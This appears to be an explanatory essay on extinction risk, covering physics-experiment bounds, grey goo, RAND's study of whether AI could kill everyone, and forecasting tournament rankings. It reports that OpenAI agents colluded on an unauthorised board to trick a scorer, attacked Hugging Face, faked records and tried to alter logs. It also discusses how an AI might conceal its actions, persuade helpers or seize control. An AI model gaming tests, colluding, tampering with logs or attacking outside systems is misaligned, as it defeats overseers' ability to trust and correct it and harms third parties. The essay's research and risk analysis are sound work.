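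Some physicists proposed an easier standard, under which an experiment would be acceptable if it was less likely to end humanity than an asteroid was. Kent puts the asteroid risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies does not excuse a factory that kills its neighbours. A better reply is that research also has benefits, and a discovery might save many future lives. Kent accepts this, but points out that such benefits would make a risk worth taking without making it negligible.

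### Correcting for the fact that we are here

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began colliding particles in 2000 without destroying the Earth, but nobody would be here to record the result if it had. The Earth's long survival could mislead people in the same way as humanity's track record.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped. They therefore look for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's own survival.

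The survival of all the other planets is evidence that black holes and strangelets rarely destroy planets, because people would still be here to notice if Mars had turned into strange matter two billion years ago. This assumes that the destruction of one planet would not also destroy the Earth. The survival of many very old stars is further evidence.

That method fails for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at almost the same moment as any sign of what it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ is the average time before a region is destroyed, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−t/τ). With a short τ, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, so τ is probably long. They combined this reasoning with an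 estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time:

| Confidence | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | More than 2.5 billion years |
| 99 per cent | More than 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9 per cent | More than 1.1 billion years |

Nobody knows how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve, but that time cancels out of the calculation.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), Kent objected to an earlier version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. A strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so strangelets do not make late-forming planets any rarer among those with observers. The Earth's age is therefore no evidence about the risk from strangelets. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In the version described here, dated the day of his withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank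 him for spotting a loophole and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. The argument works in that case because a decayed region could never form a habitable planet.

Tegmark and Bostrom round their result to at most one catastrophe per billion years. They cite Jaffe and colleagues' finding that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause such a disaster. This gives a limit of 1 in a trillion a year for colliders. Kent also pointed out in his comment that the factor was only 10 on the most cautious assumptions, which would weaken the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year. This objection does not depend on the Earth's age.

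| Figure | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious limit | 1 in a million | 8,300 |
| CERN group's limit | 2 in a billion | 17 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom's limit | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
| Kent's standard, present lives only | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 |

Even Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is a thousand times too weak to meet Kent's standard. It is much more useful for natural events, where it puts the chance of the Earth being destroyed in the next century below about 1 in 10 million. It does not cover natural disasters that kill people without making the planet permanently lifeless, or dangers that exist only because of new technology.

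### Machines that consume the biosphere

Self-replicating machines are one such danger. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from the materials around them. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. With unlimited supplies, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. People called this scenario "grey goo". If such machines consumed every plant and animal, anyone in a shelter would starve once the stores ran out.

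Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 how fast this could really happen. He called it global ecophagy, the eating of the environment. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery uses energy, most of which ends up as heat. Freitas assumed about 100 million joules for each kilogram. The average heating of the Earth's surface is then:

(energy per kilogram × mass of living matter) / (time × area of the Earth)

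Living things contain roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter. If the machines took 20 months to consume it, they would release about 4 watts of heat per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Freitas likewise found that the machines would take about 20 months if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C. If they finished in a week, they would release about 350 watts per square metre, more than the Earth now absorbs from the Sun.

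Freitas concluded that people watching for the machines' heat could detect them early enough to stop them. People would also need a way to destroy the machines, and Freitas proposed defensive devices for this. Nobody has built either the machines or the defensive devices.

The machines would also have trouble finding enough energy. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter releases less than 20 million joules, a fifth of what Freitas assumed they would need. They would have to get the rest from sunlight or some other source, which would limit their speed. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes under ideal conditions, but they too run short of resources, and other organisms eat them.

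The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that such machines could work, arguing that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick to place individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already build complex molecules with molecular machinery. Cells show that microscopic self-replication is possible, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, so they are much weaker evidence that someone could build a machine able to digest almost anything and outcompete existing life.

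In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating machines of this kind were a realistic prospect in the foreseeable future. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so a runaway replicator would be unlikely to arise by accident and difficult to build on purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions atomically precise manufacturing, the technology behind these proposals, in a single sentence on "theorised but as yet undeveloped" dangers. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of ecophagy. Mirror bacteria are a more credible version of the same danger because they would copy themselves the way living cells already do.

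## What an AI would need in order to kill everyone

An AI that set out to kill everyone could use several of the hazards described above together and target the people each one missed. It would still have to reach people who live in many places and depend on different things. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think extinction needs a separate argument. Showing that an AI could cripple the banks, start a regional war or even cause an unprecedented global disaster does not show that it could kill the last survivors.

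Sienicki and Sienicki break the argument into steps. An AI's actions must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread, and people must fail to stop them. If civilisation collapses as a result, survival and recovery must also fail. Each step needs separate evidence, and we can infer little about the last step from strong evidence for the early ones. They give no probability of extinction, and they warn that closing one route would not make people safe if others stayed open.

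### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The sceptical team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse with survivors did not count as extinction.

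They first considered nuclear war, and they think some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. That is too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is only a rough guide, since less soot could still ruin harvests, but the conclusion is consistent with the famine models described earlier.

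The RAND team judged disease a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design diseases that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main difficulty is that communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so the AI would need some other way to reach them. The team could not decide how likely this was but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

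Their third scenario was a deliberately heated planet. They concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move to cooler places, near the poles if necessary. But greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere cool enough, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might falsify their hypothesis, though it was unclear to them what an AI would contribute.

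Their strongest case for extinction is therefore a danger that people could in principle create without AI. The hypothesis is also much easier to refute than to confirm. One convincing scenario would refute it, but even if every scenario examined is unconvincing, an AI might be able to use a method nobody has considered.

The team also accepted that a capable attacker might combine methods. No single method would then have to kill everyone, as long as another killed the people it missed. The three separate verdicts therefore understate the danger of a combined attack.

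### Four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone. It would need extinction as its objective and control of the physical systems that create the threat. It would also have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed, and it would have to keep working after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

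Today's AI systems seem to fall well short of what they would need to kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February, before some of the evidence described below.

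Needing four things makes an event less likely than needing one, but how much less depends on how closely they are linked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each requirement has a 50 per cent chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

But the last three all depend on the AI's ability, so a single large advance might provide all three at once. In that case the chance would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

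### An aim to cause extinction

Axios reports that experts generally agree current chatbots are not plotting to end the world. The best recent evidence of what AI systems do pursue is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their ability to break into software. One agent, unable to solve its task honestly, set up a message board where others could join it.

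*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, used the unauthorised board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.

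Hundreds of AI agents can take part in an attack on an outside company to get a better test score, which is good evidence that serious harm does not require a harmful aim. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because cheating on a test gives an agent no reason to hunt down survivors such as herders or submarine crews. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

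A person could also supply the aim. In the RAND team's disease scenario, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would not need the aim, because it could make the Earth unlivable as a side effect of its industry. The RAND team did not examine that scenario, so their verdict on accidents does not cover it. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale involved. To push the Earth from the 240 watts per square metre that it now absorbs to the 282 at which a runaway greenhouse would begin, industry would have to release:

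(282 − 240) W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ W

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so this is roughly 1,000 times as much. The energy would have to come from something other than the sunlight that already warms the Earth, such as nuclear fusion. People would die of heat well before industry grew that large, but they would have years to notice the growth. An AI could cause extinction this way without intending to, but only if it already controlled an enormous industry and nobody could stop it.

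### Control over physical systems

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that an AI could reach nuclear weapons. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, she points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet and that their engineers follow much stricter standards than ordinary software companies. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Her example also shows that malware can reach an isolated system if a person carries it in.

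The RAND team similarly wrote that strict safeguards now prevent an AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if a government gave AI a part in the decision to use them or if an AI gained unauthorised access. They also considered an AI that deceived the officials who make that decision. Khlaaf's objection applies least to deception, because a false warning does not have to pass through the weapon's own controls.

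Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, makes a similar objection about disease. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one piece out of order can ruin the whole model. If a good design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be easy. He adds that designs for chemical weapons are already public, but that laws, police and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare.

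Soares replies that an AI might use an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the work, since researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Both replies depend on abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Xing has good evidence that knowledge alone is not enough while governments still function and suppliers still check their customers. His argument would be much weaker if an AI already ran the laboratories and the agencies that police them.

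Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction between intelligence and practical power. We can infer little about what a system can do from a high test score until we know which tools it has, what it has permission to do and who acts on its advice. They also argue that an AI without a body can still do harm, since it can act through software and people. But they caution that experiments in which models use software tools do not show that AI could run critical infrastructure reliably.

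The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI agents can break into computer systems outside the company that runs them, but not that they could take over a chemical plant or a missile base. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet by infecting computers everywhere, possibly causing billions of dollars in damage, according to Gulf News. Attacks on public power and water supplies could kill people, but they would do little to those who have never had either.

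Robots could give an AI more direct control. In a separate paper on robotics, researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could help if people applied them properly. Most of those robots don't exist yet, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his humanoid robot, Optimus, to the public.

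### Help from people, and concealment

The evidence for persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The researchers compared the shifts in rating with the effect of a neutral chat about something else.

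| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, in a second experiment | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a larger estimated effect than the AI. In another experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

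The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI that chose how to communicate would not have that limit and could hold millions of conversations at once.

But supporting a policy or giving to a children's charity is very different from helping to kill everyone. A single conversation about politics also gives people little reason to be suspicious. The average shift may also be the wrong measure, because if only one person in a million would knowingly help, that would still be 8,300 people worldwide. But to find them, the AI would have to approach many others who might raise the alarm. It could avoid this problem by deceiving helpers about the purpose of their work, which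 Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

The AI would also have to hide. In the Hugging Face investigation, more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records that agents had deliberately produced, although the ones the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot. Agents also tried to change the logs of their actions, but the investigators found no case where they altered the original record.

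Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so some of this activity went on for weeks before the attack. The investigation covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

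Hiding preparations for extinction would be much harder than hiding messages between programs. The RAND team thinks that in the heating scenario, the AI would have to conceal large-scale manufacturing, its effects on the atmosphere, and its purpose. Disease might need less preparation, but once people began to die, the AI could no longer hide the danger from communities that could still isolate themselves.

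### Carrying on without people

If most people died, power stations and data centres would soon lose the workers who keep them running. According to The Sociable, the RAND team wrote that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that stopped working at that point could not search for the last survivors, so its ability to run without those workers would affect whether the catastrophe became extinction.

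Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says self-sufficiency seems to be necessary for AIs to kill everyone. A self-sufficient population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans (Cotra, 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*). It would need robots to run its mines, factories and power stations, and to make more chips and robots. Cotra thinks such a population could plausibly exist within 5 to 10 years.

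Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee differ partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. People also heal and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be useless for most jobs.

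Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots, unlike software, are physical objects, so companies have to build each one. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years, 100 million after about thirteen and a billion after about seventeen. Cotra expects an AI civilisation to need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. They may therefore disagree about the date partly because they disagree about how many robots it would need.

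Durability could matter as much as production. In a steady state, the number of working robots is:

yearly production × average working life in years

In the tenth year of that example, factories would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted ten years, that output could maintain a workforce of 50 million. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time.

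Lee's other doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a very capable AI might do without ordinary robots by developing small self-replicating machines based partly on biology, though nobody has built those either.

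An AI might still need some human workers long after it no longer needed most people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, with robots doing the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world need workers on site. Even Cotra's lower figure is above some estimates of how many people could continue the species, so an AI that kept a few thousand men and women as workers might not cause extinction.

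Cotra's milestone also requires an AI to be able to grow indefinitely, whereas to kill the last survivors it would only have to keep searching until nobody was left. That search could take a long time. In the earlier example of 100 hunted groups, the chance of finding them all was 60 per cent after fifty years but only about 2 in a million after twenty, so a store of spare parts that lasted twenty years would almost certainly not be enough.

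### If control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects that the RAND team studied how an AI could kill everyone rather than how it could first gain control. People rarely seize power by killing everyone they mean to rule. The Netherlands, with a population of about 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory concludes that an AI, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired workers, could gain control by killing very few people, and could then kill the rest by any means and over any length of time.

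The same proportion of today's population would be about 1 million people. That figure understates what it took to make even the Netherlands surrender, because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion and the threat to bomb other cities. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war and did not surrender. But the Observatory does not need the exact ratio to argue that people can lose control of their future in a disaster far smaller than any the RAND team examined.

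An AI that already governed openly would find several of the four requirements easier to meet. It would command factories and laboratories, and it would have much less to hide. It could keep people working until it had built enough robots to replace them. Xing's and Khlaaf's objections would be much weaker, since both rely on people guarding supplies and weapons against an intruder.

The AI would still need either a reason to kill everyone or an industry large enough to kill them as a side effect, and it would have to be able to manage without people before the last of them died. An AI that controlled governments would not automatically control North Sentinel Island or families hiding in the mountains, but it could take as long as it needed to look for them.

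The Observatory also asks why a far more capable AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know. Neither the RAND team nor anyone else can answer that. Soares likewise says he worries about an AI that could develop more advanced weapons of its own, not one that takes ours. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make laws. His standard is reasonable for judging a particular scenario, but it is a poor reason to assume that no unknown method exists, because nobody can supply evidence in advance for a method that nobody knows.

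The RAND team can answer whether known methods would let an AI kill everyone while people were still free to resist and hide. Vermeer uses the answer to recommend cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would also protect people from human attackers. They would offer little protection from an AI that had already taken control, because the AI would decide whether they continued.

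## How the last survivors change the ranking of risks

Money and attention are limited, so anyone choosing between measures like Vermeer's needs some idea of which hazards are most likely to cause extinction. An extinction-only ranking orders hazards by that probability and gives no weight to any lesser outcome, even a war that kills half of humanity.

### An invented example

The earlier example of two hazards showed that the one that causes fewer catastrophes can still be more likely to cause extinction. To see how large an error would reverse such an order, suppose that hazard N has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that 1 in 1,000 of its catastrophes leaves no survivors. Hazard A has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but half of its catastrophes leave no survivors.

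| Hazard | Catastrophe | Nobody survives, given a catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| A | 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

N is ten times as likely as A to cause a catastrophe (10 per cent against 1 per cent), but A is fifty times as likely to cause extinction. This is because a catastrophe would lead to extinction with a probability of 50 per cent for A and only 0.1 per cent for N. N would become the larger extinction risk only if its figure were above 5 per cent, so A would still rank first even if the 0.1 per cent estimate were forty times too low.

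### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts answered the same questions about several real hazards. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams, and then revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023 that few people changed their minds.

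In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also lists the superforecasters' median estimates for other hazards. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) gives the figures for disease. The last column shows the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

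| Hazard, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4 per cent | 0.074 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| AI | 2.13 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Natural pathogens | 1 per cent | 0.0018 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.85 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05 per cent | 0.0043 per cent | 9 per cent |

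When the risks are ranked by extinction rather than catastrophe, AI overtakes nuclear weapons, and natural pathogens drop from third place to last. If the medians are added together as a rough measure, AI accounts for about a quarter of the listed catastrophe risk and about four-fifths of the listed extinction risk.

Experts on each hazard gave higher figures, and a different order.

| Hazard, by 2100 | Experts | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
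|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About 30 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 8 per cent | 0.55 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 4 per cent | 1 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Natural pathogens | 7 | 1.5 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

For these experts, AI comes first either way, and engineered pathogens overtake nuclear weapons. But each row comes from a different group of specialists, so the order partly depends on how worried each group tends to be.

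The ratios are only rough conditional probabilities. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 4 and 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The medians are 4 and 0.1 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.5 per cent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50, 0.25 and 1 per cent, so the median ratio is 1 per cent. An extinction that took decades might also not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, because it might never kill 10 per cent of people within five years.

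The tournament's threshold of 5,000 people matters most for hazards that could leave only a few thousand survivors. A disease that missed only a handful of islands might do this, and so might an AI that kept a small group in an enclosure. Both would count as extinction in the tournament, even if the species continued.

The ranking also depends on the date. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.001 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2030, ten times their figure for AI. They thought non-human causes were four times as likely as AI to end humanity by then. For extinction by 2050, they ranked AI above nuclear weapons, at 0.03 per cent against 0.01 per cent.

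### Newer figures

The AI figures are old, because forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly. The median estimate was 1 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts. Without the assumption, their median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 0.225 per cent and 2 per cent. Anyone who now expects such AI sooner than the forecasters did has a reason to rank AI further ahead of other risks.

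Most of the more recent estimates cover a single hazard. Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after an AI takeover happens to match the AI experts' ratio, though a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent within a decade is more than three times the AI experts' figure for the whole period to 2100.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who estimated the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Ten million people is about 0.1 per cent of humanity, so the answers can improve estimates of how likely a nuclear disaster is, but they are almost no help in estimating whether anyone would survive a much larger one.

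### The disagreement grows towards the last step

Superforecasters and experts disagree much more about extinction than about lesser disasters. Engineered pathogens are the clearest example because the tournament and its surveys covered them at three levels of severity.

| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 1 per cent of people | 4 per cent | 10.25 per cent | 2.6 |
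| Kills over 10 per cent of people | 0.85 per cent | 4 per cent | 4.7 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 100 |

Dividing the bottom row by the top row implies that superforecasters expect about 1 in 400 engineered pandemics that kill over 1 per cent of people to end in extinction, while the experts expect about 1 in 10.

A gap this large can reverse a practical decision. Clancy asked whether faster science is worthwhile if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. He converted the forecasts into yearly extinction risks of 1 in 625,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 for experts. In his more realistic model, an extra year of scientific progress is worth the risk under the superforecasters' figure unless humanity's long-term future is worth more than about 19,000 years of its present welfare. Under the experts' figure, that threshold is 95 years.

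Forecasts of nuclear risk also differ more about extinction than about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* compares superforecasters, three groups of experts and a sample of college graduates. Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 run from 4 to 10 per cent, a factor of 2.5, while their estimates for extinction run from 0.074 to 2 per cent, a factor of 27.

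The institute suggests that superforecasters and nuclear experts may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. But expecting a severe nuclear winter is not enough to explain a high estimate of extinction risk, because even in the severe famine models, about a billion people still have food.

An even larger disagreement appears in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an analysis by a contractor for ALLFED. It multiplies the yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war, the chance that the world then cannot produce enough food, and the chance that everyone dies as a result:

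1.31% × 4.22% × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 5.5 in 10 billion a year

The first two factors give about a 0.055 per cent chance of a global food shortage each year. The superforecasters' 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.053 per cent a year, so the two estimates of how often a nuclear disaster on this scale would happen are nearly equal. But the superforecasters' ratio of 1.9 per cent is more than 18,000 times the contractor's 1 in a million.

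With the contractor's figure of 1 in a million, nuclear war would fall from first place among the superforecasters' catastrophes to last place for extinction, behind asteroids and natural disease. The contractor concludes that the tournament massively overestimated the nuclear risk. But the contractor's figure is a judgement too. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the true figure was 1 in 100, the average would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, though nuclear war would still be in last place. The contractor accepts that people should distrust models that produce such tiny risks, but replies that a war that killed everyone would be far outside anything in the historical record.

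### Ord's table

The most widely quoted ranking is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the next century.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

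These figures include the risk of permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, which billions of people might survive, so they are only upper limits on Ord's estimates of extinction risk.

Ranking extinction risks from the table requires knowing how much of each figure is extinction. Suppose that half of Ord's risk from engineered pandemics is extinction, but only a tenth of his risk from AI is, because in the other cases an AI takes control and leaves people alive. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 60 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 100 from AI, so engineered pandemics rank above AI. Nuclear war and climate change have equal figures in the table, but their chances of causing extinction could also be very different.

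Reviews sometimes overlook the difference between existential risk and extinction risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that he may use the two terms interchangeably, then cites Ord's 1 in 30 in a sentence about "full human extinction" from an engineered organism. A reader could easily mistake Ord's figure, which is for existential risk, for an extinction estimate.

Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on disease, avoids this by labelling which outcome each source estimated. Her list also shows that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 0.17 per cent chance that disease would kill over 95 per cent of humanity by 2100, which would leave about 415 million people. The tournament's disease experts gave a higher chance, 1 per cent, to a far more extreme outcome, a fall below 5,000 people.

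### Testing AI's lead

Superforecasters and experts both rank AI first among extinction risks. AI would lose that rank if it usually spared some people, for any of the reasons that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss. In the superforecasters' figures, nuclear weapons would rank first if AI spared enough people to avoid extinction in more than 81 per cent of the cases now counted as extinction. In the experts' figures, engineered pathogens would rank first if AI did so in more than 67 per cent of those cases.

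But the forecasters had already considered this. Some argued that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. The superforecasters' ratio of 18 per cent implies that more than four in five AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive, so a large further discount would partly count the same doubt twice.

AI's lead also looks smaller among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The top fifth put the chance of AI extinction at 0.088 per cent, barely above the 0.074 per cent that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear weapons. But this comparison makes the gap between AI and nuclear weapons look too small, because people who scored well on this test gave lower estimates for every kind of risk.

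Delayed extinction would help the hazards that cause the most catastrophes. Let d be the share of catastrophes with survivors that end in extinction later. The total chance of extinction is then:

extinction + d × (catastrophe − extinction)

| d | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 per cent | 0.074 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.0018 per cent |
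| 1 per cent | 0.40 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 0.018 per cent | 0.012 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.47 per cent | 0.27 per cent | 0.052 per cent | 0.052 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.73 per cent | 0.86 per cent | 0.18 per cent | 0.20 per cent |

In these figures, which come from the superforecasters, nuclear weapons pass AI when d reaches about 14 per cent. That is a very high share for catastrophes that may kill only a tenth of humanity, since most of them would leave billions of people to recover. In the experts' figures, AI stays first whatever d is, because the experts also thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

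The share could also differ between hazards. People who survived a nuclear war could spread out and rebuild, while people who survived an AI takeover might depend on the AI for as long as it lasted. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, superforecasters gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2200, three times their figure for 2100. Survivors dying out could explain some of that increase, but so could new disasters.

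An engineered organism that isolation could not keep out would challenge AI's place in the ranking more directly. The forecasters answered two years before the 38 scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria, so probably few of them were considering such an organism. To match AI, engineered pathogens would need a conditional extinction probability of 45 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent on the superforecasters' figures, and 75 per cent instead of 25 per cent on the experts' figures.

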